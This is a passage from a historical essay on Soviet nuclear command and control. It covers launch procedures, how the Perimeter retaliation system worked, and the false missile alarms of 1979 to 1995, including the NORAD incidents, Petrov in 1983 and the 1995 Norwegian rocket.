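Officers then had to validate the alarm. It passed through the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, although the largest alarms may have gone straight to the top, with the assessments following later. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, duty officers would check satellite images, among other things, and senior officers had terminals showing the scale of the possible attack and where the warheads would land.

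If the alarm seemed genuine, the General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call over Kavkaz, a secure network reserved for the leadership. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Outsiders don't know exactly whose presence was essential, but Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

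If the people on the call agreed, they would send the preliminary command from terminals of Kazbek, the automated command system for the nuclear forces. The portable terminal is the Cheget, the Russian "nuclear briefcase", and each of the three officials has one. Ryabikhin reports that permission takes effect only when the code arrives from at least two of the three. The briefcases entered service around 1985, so leaders in the 1970s presumably had to act from an office or a command post.

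The preliminary command connected parts of the system that were normally disconnected, so that a launch order could pass through them, but it did not launch any missiles. Because the step was reversible, the leaders could take it on fairly weak evidence. An American president responding to warning of an attack has to decide in the same few minutes whether to launch, which cannot be reversed.

After that the General Staff would wait for proof, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then could the leaders order a launch. They could also decide not to respond. Khromov told Podvig that the leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, go unanswered, assuming it was an accident.

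*Strategic Command and Control*, from the Federation of American Scientists, instead describes a Soviet system built on launch on warning, in which the General Staff held the codes and could start an attack with or without the politicians' permission. The 2001 chapter also treats launch on warning as one of the main options. In its account, a launch order depended on a "missile attack" signal from the sensors rather than on explosions. To strike first, the leaders would have had to get the command post to generate that signal manually.

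Part of the disagreement comes from translation. Western writers often rendered the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning. Khromov insisted that it meant firing after the first warheads had landed, and Danilevich's interviewers translated it as launch under attack. Khromov's account deserves more weight than outsiders' inferences, and the notes to the 2001 chapter acknowledge that almost no information on the command system was available. But he was describing what the procedure required, and Podvig accepts that the equipment would have allowed the leaders to fire on warning alone.

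### Brezhnev and the button

The best evidence of how Soviet leaders felt about ordering a nuclear launch comes from a 1972 exercise, which Danilevich attended and described to Hines and colleagues twenty years later. It was the last of three exercises on the results of an American first strike, and Brezhnev, Kosygin and Grechko took part. The General Staff told them that the strike would reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength, kill 80 million citizens, destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry and cover its European part with lethal radiation.

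The programme included three launches of real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had a button to press. Danilevich, standing nearby, remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely just an exercise.

This account is one man's first-hand memory. Danilevich had told Hines in an earlier interview that Brezhnev trembled when exercises required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. His reaction suggests that a Soviet leader found the decision terrifying even when he knew it would have no consequences. Brezhnev also disliked thinking about military matters and left most of them to his defence ministers.

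His fear affected the planning less than one might expect. Danilevich said that the General Staff "buried" the results because they were bad for morale. In later studies it adjusted the models to make the damage look smaller, for example by assuming that more warheads would miss or fail to explode. Danilevich was also unsure what a leader would have done in a real war. He said that the Soviet Union would probably have used its weapons once events passed a certain threshold, but also that "you might not find the man who will press that button". An adversary could not have known which was true either, and by Schelling's reasoning that uncertainty might have been enough to deter it.

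### Fear of decapitation

Leaders who waited for explosions to confirm an attack might die in them. This risk existed from the start but became much more worrying around 1980, as new American weapons threatened to reach the leadership with little or no warning.

Submarine missiles could already arrive quickly if the submarine came close enough, but they had been too inaccurate to use against hardened command posts. The US Navy was now developing Trident II, which would be accurate enough. In July 1980, Jimmy Carter signed a directive that gave American planners more reason to aim at Soviet command posts and communications.

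Moscow was most alarmed by the Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles that NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy in Europe. The first arrived in late 1983. Danilevich put the Pershing's flight time to vital regions of the Soviet Union at six minutes, compared with 32 to 35 minutes for Soviet missiles flying to the United States. He said that the General Staff saw it as a great threat to the country's political and administrative centres. By American figures, the Pershing II could not quite reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet officials credited it with a longer range. The cruise missiles were slower, but the Soviet Union had no means of detecting them.

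The Soviet Union had partly provoked NATO's missile deployment. In the late 1970s it had deployed a new mobile missile, the SS-20, which could strike all of western Europe, and NATO presented its own deployment as a response. Danilevich admitted that the General Staff had not foreseen this response.

A six-minute missile flight would leave almost no time to check the alarm and contact the leaders. The leaders' health was also a problem. Brezhnev had a massive stroke in January 1976, and the American analysts who interviewed his former officials concluded that he was largely inactive from then on.

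Sources disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to expecting an attack. Heuser, in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, writes that the eastern side saw NATO's exercises in the early 1980s as possible cover for a surprise attack, and that the crisis led to a Soviet nuclear alert. Danilevich remembered great tension, especially in 1983, but denied that the General Staff ever had a "war scare". He blamed the KGB, which he thought incompetent in military matters, for exaggerating the danger. Planners could still worry that a strike would succeed even if they did not expect one.

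The Soviet Union responded partly by spreading out its means of command. It built reserve command posts and added communication channels, including Perimeter's command missiles. In a crisis it could also deploy command posts on aircraft and trains. The preliminary command, which enabled a launch order from the leaders, also came to authorise at least one reserve command post to issue the order itself, under conditions that included the loss of the leadership. The leaders might therefore give their last command before they knew whether an attack was real.

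The other response was to shorten the wait. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving from riding out an attack before retaliating towards launching under attack. The missiles then had to survive nearby explosions, so engineers hardened everything from the electronics to the outer casing. The heavy R-36M2 missile got a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

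He also said that ride-out remained the preferred option because it was easier to carry out and gave the leaders more time. Launch under attack mainly made it harder for an attacker to be confident of the result. But it required an order in the short time between the first explosions and when warheads reached the silos, and Moscow was likely to be among the first places hit.

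## How Perimeter worked, step by step

Perimeter began in the early 1970s, when Soviet planners worried that an enemy could jam the radio links that carried orders from the General Staff to the missile units. Their idea, according to Missilery.info's *Command Missile System (15P011) Perimeter System (15E601) with 15A11 missile*, was to put a powerful transmitter on a missile, fire it in an emergency and have it broadcast the launch order from above. The site draws on a history of Yuzhnoye, the Ukrainian design bureau that the government assigned to the job by decree on 30 August 1974. The United States had had rockets of this type since 1963.

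That original purpose did not require sensors or a bunker, because a living leader could have used the rocket to reach the silos after an attack had cut the cables. It is unclear when the designers added the arrangement that later made the system famous, which was meant for a leadership that could no longer give orders.

### Development, 1974 to 1985

Yuzhnoye had a preliminary design by December 1975. The bureau first planned to use the MR UR-100, an intercontinental missile that NATO called the SS-17, then switched to an improved version. The modified missile, indexed 15A11, carried a radio package from a design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute instead of warheads. The package had to keep a constant orientation in flight, so engineers steadied it with jets of cold compressed gas. Reusing this technique from an earlier project saved time and money.

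Flight tests began in 1979 at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan, using two experimental silos and a command post that could launch the missile remotely. The first missile, launched on 26 December, carried a dummy transmitter. It climbed to about 4,000 kilometres and came down 4,500 kilometres away.

That is a very high path for such a short distance, and the height gave the missile wide radio coverage. From a height *h*, a transmitter has a line of sight to everything within a ground distance of *R* × arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius and the angle is in radians. For a height of 4,000 kilometres, this is about 5,800 kilometres, enough to cover all the Soviet missile fields from above the middle of the country. A missile on that path also stays up for about 45 minutes, so it could repeat its message many times.

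A state commission under General Korobushin of the Strategic Rocket Forces oversaw the tests. It had ten missiles available but was satisfied after seven launches, six of them successful and one partly so. During the tests, the transmitter in flight sent orders that launched real missiles of three types. Engineers had added extra antennas and new receivers to the launchers for these missiles, and they later made the same changes at every launcher and command post in the Rocket Forces. They also checked that the equipment would survive the effects of nuclear explosions, partly at the Novaya Zemlya nuclear test site. While the test flights were still going on, the government expanded the system's task to include getting orders to missile submarines, to bombers on the ground and in the air, and to the command posts of the navy and air force.

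The dates become less certain after that. Missilery.info gives March 1982 as the end of the flight tests in one passage and 1986 in another. The earlier date may refer to the rocket and the later one to the wider system, but that is a guess. The site dates the start of combat duty to January 1985. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, also gives 1985. Thompson, then an editor at Wired magazine, relied heavily on Yarynich, the former Rocket Forces officer. In a radio interview with Thompson carried by KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, the host gave the year as 1984.

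Some of the system existed before any of these dates. Yarynich visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The Rocket Forces probably took the finished system into service formally in January 1985, and parts of it may have been usable earlier.

### The parts

The name Perimeter is used both narrowly and broadly. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) describes it as "just a communication system" that sends launch orders to silos by rocket when other lines are gone. Journalists usually also include the reserve command post that, if the leaders were dead, would decide whether to use the rockets. The difference matters because a rocket will carry any order with the right codes, whether it comes from the general secretary or a duty officer.

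The command post was a concrete sphere deep underground. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a 2009 book about the system, said three duty officers staffed it. In an account on Daily Kos (2009) that closely matches his, there were three or four officers, and the post was in a small town outside Moscow. That location fits reasonably well with *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, in which Blair (1993) described a radio bunker at Chekhov, about 40 miles south of the capital. Blair mentioned only "a small team" there to carry out mechanical procedures, a much smaller role than Hoffman gave the officers.

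The sensors had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Korobushin, who had overseen the flight tests, told American interviewers in 1992 that the system also reacted to light. Each of these effects can have causes other than a nuclear explosion. An earthquake shakes the ground, lightning produces a flash, and a reactor accident releases radiation. A nuclear explosion near the surface produces all of the effects within a short time, including a powerful blast wave, so a combination of readings is far better evidence than any single one. Nobody outside the programme has published the rule for combining the readings, so it is not publicly known how many sensors had to be triggered or how many explosions counted as an attack.

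Accounts also differ on where the sensors were. Blair described devices that detected explosions near the bunker, while Thompson described a network for detecting a hit on Soviet soil. Sensors placed only around Moscow would have missed an attack on distant silos, but such an attack would have left the leaders alive to respond in the normal way.

Other equipment monitored communications with the General Staff. In Blair's version, it registered a break in the connection. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), summarising Thompson, says the system tried to reach political and military leaders. In either version, the equipment could detect only silence, which might mean that the leaders were dead or that they were alive on an aircraft with a broken radio. In Podvig's stricter version, the reserve post had to establish that both the leadership and the General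 Staff's central command post were gone. He does not explain how officers in a sealed bunker would do this.

If an order went out, it would travel first by low-frequency radio. Blair described a buried antenna near the bunker that could reach the command missiles up to 600 miles away. Low-frequency waves follow the curve of the Earth and are disrupted less than short waves when nuclear explosions disturb the upper atmosphere. They carry little information, but a launch order written in advance is short enough to send this way.

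The command missiles would record the order and launch themselves. Blair reported in 1993 that they were based in SS-17 silos and on mobile launchers for the newer SS-25. The SS-17 is the MR UR-100, so his account and the design bureau's history agree on the silo-based version.

Perimeter's signal went through receivers in the silos straight to the launch equipment, whereas the American command rocket broadcast to crews, who would still have had to turn their keys. Blair reported that even truck-mounted missiles would fire on receiving Perimeter's signal. Podvig agrees that missiles could launch without the crews of their regiment or division, but he points out that this has very little to do with automatic retaliation, because someone still has to originate the order. Removing the crews also removed a check on mistaken orders. Officers had been able to ignore the faulty alert order of the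 mid-1970s, but officers at a silo would not have had that chance with an order from a command missile.

### The conditions in order

A launch through the bunker depended on several conditions. Some details of these conditions are documented by a technical history or foreign tracking. Others rest mainly on the word of one participant, Yarynich, and outsiders have inferred the rest.

1. Someone at the top activates the system. This comes from Yarynich, with support from the unnamed Russian designers and operators whom Blair interviewed. They differ on who that person is. Thompson wrote of "a high official" and, in the radio interview, of somebody in the defence ministry. In Blair's account the General Staff sends the activating message. For Podvig the authority comes from the preliminary command, which needs the political leadership. These versions are compatible if the leaders decide and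 the General Staff transmits.
2. The sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The condition again comes from Yarynich and Blair's interviewees. Any statement about how large an attack would satisfy it is inference.
3. The bunker loses contact with the General Staff. The sources for this are the same. That the leaders are therefore dead is an inference, and the system's designers were the ones who made it.
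4. Launch authority passes to the officers in the bunker. This depends mainly on Yarynich. Blair's 1993 article instead has the equipment form the launch order itself once the first three conditions hold. Outsiders still dispute how automatic the system was.
5. The officers send the order, and the command missiles relay it to the silos. The relay is documented, because test missiles launched in this way. The officers' freedom to refuse is not. Yarynich insisted on it to Thompson, saying that the people in the facility "can" launch and asking to underline the word.

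The Daily Kos account gives the same conditions in a different order, as a checklist for the officers, who check whether the switch was on, whether the lines were cut, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. In Thompson's account, the system makes the checks before it hands over authority, so the officers receive the result instead of judging the evidence themselves. The order doesn't affect whether a launch is possible, since all the conditions must hold.

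Thompson also says that if the sensors detected an explosion but the line to the General Staff stayed open, the system would wait, probably 15 minutes to an hour. If it detected no further signs of attack in that time, it would shut down, because the designers assumed that people who could order retaliation were still alive. In the radio interview, he left out the wait and said the system would shut off once it had made contact. The time range is Thompson's estimate, and he names no source for the shutdown rule, so this is the least well-supported step in the sequence.

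Taken literally, the rule also leaves a gap. If a single warhead lands and the line stays open for an hour, the system shuts down. A second wave could then kill the leaders while the system is off, unless someone had switched it on again. The designers may well have provided for this, but no published version of the rule covers it.

Much of this agreement between sources may come from one man, Yarynich. Thompson notes that he and Blair had both been writing about Perimeter since 1993, and Hoffman knew him too. Blair said that American officials had corroborated key details from his Russian interviewees, but did not say which. American intelligence could track rockets in flight far more easily than it could learn what officers in a buried sphere were allowed to do.

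If Yarynich is right, the whole sequence reduces to a short formula. Let *A* mean that someone has activated the system, *E* that the sensors register nuclear explosions, *C* that contact with the General Staff survives, and *H* that the officers decide to launch. Then:

launch = *A* and *E* and (not *C*) and *H*

Any one of the four conditions can block a launch, but their errors are far from independent. If they were independent, and each condition were wrong, for illustration, once in a thousand times, all four would be wrong together once in a trillion. But one nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a third country, could trigger the sensors and cut the line at the same moment. The officers would then see those two results and little else. If the leaders had switched the system on because they feared an American attack, the officers would also have reason to think that the attack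 had come.

### The test of 13 November 1984

Blair's article describes one occasion when an order passed through most of the system. That day, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them. Blair used his interviews to reconstruct how the two launches were connected.

The exercise began in Leningrad, where the General Staff had set up a simulated war room. From there it sent what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the military district around Moscow. In a real crisis the message would probably have gone from the General Staff's underground war room in Moscow to the bunker at Chekhov. It contained part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally withheld from lower levels of command. The station needed that part to assemble a valid launch order, and could then act without further help from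 above.

The station then transmitted a launch order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The missile flew until it was within radio range of a group of SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet intercontinental missiles, in Kazakhstan. From space, it relayed the order to one SS-18 that was taking part in the test. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to the usual impact area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

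Sources disagree about which type of missile served as the command missile. Blair identified it as a medium-range SS-20. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an anonymous and much less reliable article, identifies it as a 15A11. It also mentions unconfirmed reports of a separate command missile based on the SS-20, so both types may have existed at the time. Blair's version deserves more weight because he had spoken to people on both sides, but his timings are slightly odd. He gives a command missile about 30 minutes in flight, yet the SS-18 launched 40 minutes after the first missile. Either the SS-18 waited before firing or the command missile flew higher and longer than usual. A 15A11 on its 1979 test path would still have been in the air at 40 minutes.

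Whichever rocket it was, the exercise showed that a code sent from a command post, relayed by a radio station and a rocket, could launch a missile thousands of kilometres away. It provided much less evidence about the launch decision in between. No nuclear weapon exploded near Moscow that day, and the General Staff was in no danger, so somebody must have simulated the sensor readings and the broken line or skipped those steps. Blair does not say which, or what the people at the radio station did before the order went out.

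### Three cases

In the first case, the early-warning computers mistakenly report an American attack while Perimeter is off. The alarm goes to the General Staff and the leaders as usual, and nothing happens in the bunker. Even if a sensor failed and a cable broke at the same time, the officers there would have only part of the codes. Perimeter adds no danger in this case, but it gives no protection either, because the leaders could still order a launch through the ordinary channels based on the false report. Thompson writes that after the Pershing II missiles arrived in Germany, Soviet planners expected 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact, somewhat longer than the six minutes Danilevich gave for the missile's flight.

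Now suppose that the leaders react to the same false alarm by activating the system. This is the use that Yarynich emphasised. Hoffman described it as a way for a leader who did not know whether missiles were coming to let somebody else decide. The leaders wait, the predicted moment of impact passes, and no warhead lands. A flock of geese on a radar screen cannot shake the ground or raise the air pressure around Moscow, so the second condition fails. The line to the General Staff is still open, so the third fails as well. The leaders can then switch the system off. (Thompson's timed shutdown applies to a different situation, in which the sensors have registered an explosion. Whether activation would ever lapse by itself after a false alarm is unknown.)

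A mistaken launch would require several more things to go wrong while the system was on. Thompson asked Yarynich about an extreme case in which a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut all happened at once. Yarynich replied that there would still be at least one human hand to stop it. That is true if the officers really had a choice, but they would have had little to base it on. They could not look outside or telephone Moscow, and the false readings would be almost all the information they had. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis. The formula supports this, because activating the system removes one of the four barriers when people are already most inclined to believe in an attack.

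In the third case, the attack is real and kills the leadership. Perimeter's response then depends on whether somebody activated it in time. If the leaders had switched it on during a crisis days earlier, or in the few minutes between the warning and the first explosions, the officers in the bunker would be ready to act. If the missiles arrived without warning outside a crisis, the officers would feel the ground shake and lose contact with Moscow, but they would have no authority to launch and only incomplete codes. Perimeter therefore could not answer a complete surprise on its own, although this was the attack Soviet leaders had most reason to fear from missiles with such short flight times. Retaliation would have required another surviving command post that could issue a valid order.

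If the system was on, authority would pass to the officers after the sensors registered the explosions and the line to the General Staff went dead. Thompson imagines that the person in charge might be a senior minister sent down during the crisis or a 25-year-old just out of the military academy. Either would have a checklist, the training to follow it, and good reason to believe that everyone at home was dead. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

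If the officers decide to launch, the low-frequency signal goes out and the command missiles lift off from their silos. Any surviving missile that can still receive the signal launches when the order reaches it, whether or not its crew is alive. Podvig describes the aim as ensuring that at least some of the surviving missiles could be launched. The few officers who make this last human decision have no way of finding out who attacked, whether the attack has stopped, or whether someone more senior is still alive and trying to reach them.

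## The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 and what the people on duty did

The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had a few instrument readings and nobody to telephone. The people who faced the false alarms of 1979 to 1995 had more than one kind of sensor, working telephones, and colleagues at other command posts with their own screens. Four episodes became famous: American alarms in November 1979 and June 1980, a Soviet one in September 1983 and a Russian one in January 1995. The documents and specialist histories contain some worrying details, but they are less frightening than the popular versions of all four.

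### Routine alarms

Most American alarms were minor. Infrared warning satellites can mistake other things in the atmosphere or on the ground for rocket engines. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America.

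These "missile display conferences" were the lowest of three levels. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could trigger precautions such as sending up command aircraft. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Four alarms reached the middle level in those eighteen months. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes this alarm. The Pentagon told Odom that a submarine had fired a missile off the Oregon coast, and he said afterwards that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training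 exercise, and one of them seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two were the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980.

### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November the screens at NORAD's headquarters, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack, as did those at Strategic Air Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the operators had no obvious reason to suspect a glitch. The missiles seemed to be aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, which a Soviet first strike would have tried to destroy. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

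The attack was a test scenario. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that it was part of software for testing NORAD's computers and somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many accounts still repeat this mistake.

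Harold Brown, by then the defense secretary, explained to Jimmy Carter how the officers had recognised the mistake. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed the explanation to Brzezinski and suggested that Carter should have a chance to read it in full. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, people there and at Strategic Air Command had noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, although the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. They could compare the two because both command posts received some of the sensor data directly, without NORAD's computers in between.

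Brown wrote that the conference judged in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes from when the test data appeared to assess that no attack was under way. The two figures may measure to different points.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's flying command post, without the president on board. Accounts disagree about whether the alert went further. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and that nuclear bombers prepared for take-off. Brown wrote to Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in making the episode look harmless, but Carter could easily have found out if this was false, so Brown's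 version is probably right.

Brown found the outcome reassuring on the whole because people had overridden the computer. But Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alarms were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

The Soviet Union had made almost the same mistake. In January 1978 the commander of a warning radar in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting senior party official how it worked, without telling his superiors. According to Podvig, a simulated attack from China went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. A memorandum at the National Security Archive describes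 another American case, in which an operator set a switch at a satellite station in Australia to the wrong position, and test data went out as real until the test team noticed.

In response, the United States stopped testing on the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes a separate test centre that cost $16 million.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

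NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD's engineers began to investigate.

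The serious alarm came in the early hours of 3 June. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) compiled a timeline from three sources: the senators' report; the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), in which Brown informed Carter; and a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*. The sources sometimes differ by about a minute. The times below are Eastern Daylight Time.

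| Time | False display | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:21 | Pentagon: "non-threat" missiles, gone within seconds | Nothing |
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | Strategic Air Command telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 02:27 | | Strategic Air Command sounds the klaxon; bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start engines |
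| 02:28 | | NORAD reports "all clear" |
| 02:29 | Strategic Air Command's display has cleared | Crews shut down engines but stay in the aircraft |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed | Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
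| 02:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | | Pentagon duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Only the senators mention the telephone call at 02:25. The president's flying command post at Andrews Air Force Base taxied into position but did not take off.

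Hart and Goldwater learned from Air Force staff that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers decided this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

NORAD's screens never showed the false missiles because they received the data by another route. Its staff could therefore answer correctly that they saw no attack, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

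Engineers then tried to reproduce the fault by running the computers as they had run on 3 June. The fault recurred on 6 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the Maryland centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes later the crews were again starting their engines. NORAD formally reported no attack after three and a half minutes, and the Pentagon ended its conference half a minute later. But false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 17 minutes in all.

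A well-known story probably belongs to the first of these nights. Robert Gates, a future defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, and Gates blamed an exercise tape, which also points to that date. Kimball (2019), the head of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour and the jump from about 200 missiles to more than 2,000 fit June much better. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski nearly passed a false warning to the president although the duty officers already doubted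 it.

The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, since "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. But Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious", although he trusted the human safeguards. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

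Podvig is more pessimistic, because the officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet still gave a great deal of weight to a display of random numbers. He can find no good reason for the threat assessment conference at 02:49, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. The senators' explanation was that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig thinks is "way too generous". He thinks the checklists determined what the operators did. The checklists had no entry for a system that was behaving strangely and that nobody trusted, and the operators apparently did not feel free to add one.

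He traces the problem to the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. Planners who believe this write procedures to match, and the people who follow those procedures come to believe it too. He concludes that keeping a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

Podvig's judgement is a little too harsh on the events of 3 June. Strategic Air Command started engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape and the order was easy to reverse. The klaxon is therefore not good evidence that anyone believed the display. The second alarm, on 6 June, supports Podvig better. Everybody knew by then that the system was producing false numbers, but the crews still ran to their aircraft and stayed there for 13 minutes after the Pentagon had closed its conference.

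The later changes suggest that the military drew a similar conclusion. NORAD changed the format of the test messages and installed a display of what it was sending out. Brzezinski told Carter, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, about a permanent telephone link between the command posts, so that people could override a false computer warning faster. In most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before they sent crews to the bombers. In June, the officers could see both sets of data but had no instruction to compare them first.

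### September 1983: Petrov and the satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet warning satellites' command centre, south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, when NATO was preparing to hold a military exercise and deploy its new missiles. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people.

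The satellite system, Oko, had entered service the previous December. It was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov was in a good position to know this because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting the system's programs and also took regular shifts at the command centre.

Podvig gives the most careful account of the alarm. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later (the usual figure is five in all), which raised the warning to "missile attack". The alarm went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. But when they looked at the picture from the satellite, they saw no missiles. Petrov told the headquarters that the alarm was false.

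He later explained that he did not expect an attack out of nowhere, even in such a tense period, and that an American attack would not start with a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms before. Physics Today adds that ground radar, which would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. This could not have helped him much at first, because missiles from America would still have been below the radars' horizon. By most accounts he reported a false alarm before he could be sure of it.

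An official commission found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the cause was sunlight reflecting off cloud tops.

Petrov is popularly credited with saving the world. NTI is more cautious, writing in *The Man Who Saved the World* that his decision "may have" prevented an all-out nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that Petrov would have recommended launching Soviet missiles if he had followed procedure, that his judgement was one of very few safeguards, and that things could have gone very differently with another officer on duty.

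Podvig accepts Petrov's account of the night but not this conclusion. Petrov's job was to assess data from one part of the warning system. Three command centres ranked above his, and only the General Staff's could have started the launch procedure. The automatic alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff, as others did fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. If the generals and the leadership had believed the warning, under Soviet procedure they would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions, which would not have come.

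Podvig's argument is the stronger one, because the popular version assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, and most of the evidence suggests it did not. But his case depends on frightened leaders following a procedure that their equipment would have let them ignore. The preliminary command would also have carried some risk, since it removed the physical barrier to a launch order. So Petrov was one safeguard among several, and probably not the last. Nobody knows what the General Staff would have done if the officer on duty had confirmed the alarm.

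### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

The radar in the 1995 case worked correctly. On the morning of 25 January, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched from there before, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on its way towards the North Pole. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, tracked it, and the warning system apparently generated an alarm.

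In the Union of Concerned Scientists' account, the radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, and Russian nuclear forces went on full alert. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase and retrieved the launch codes. Satellites watching the American missile fields then showed no further launches, and the leaders decided it was a false alarm.

Most of this is doubtful. Yeltsin did announce the day after the launch that he had used the briefcase to talk to his military chiefs. But Podvig reports that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him that same day. The first Russian news report, from the Interfax agency, was also wrong. It quoted a defence ministry source as saying that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia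 had none in the area. Interfax withdrew the story within about an hour.

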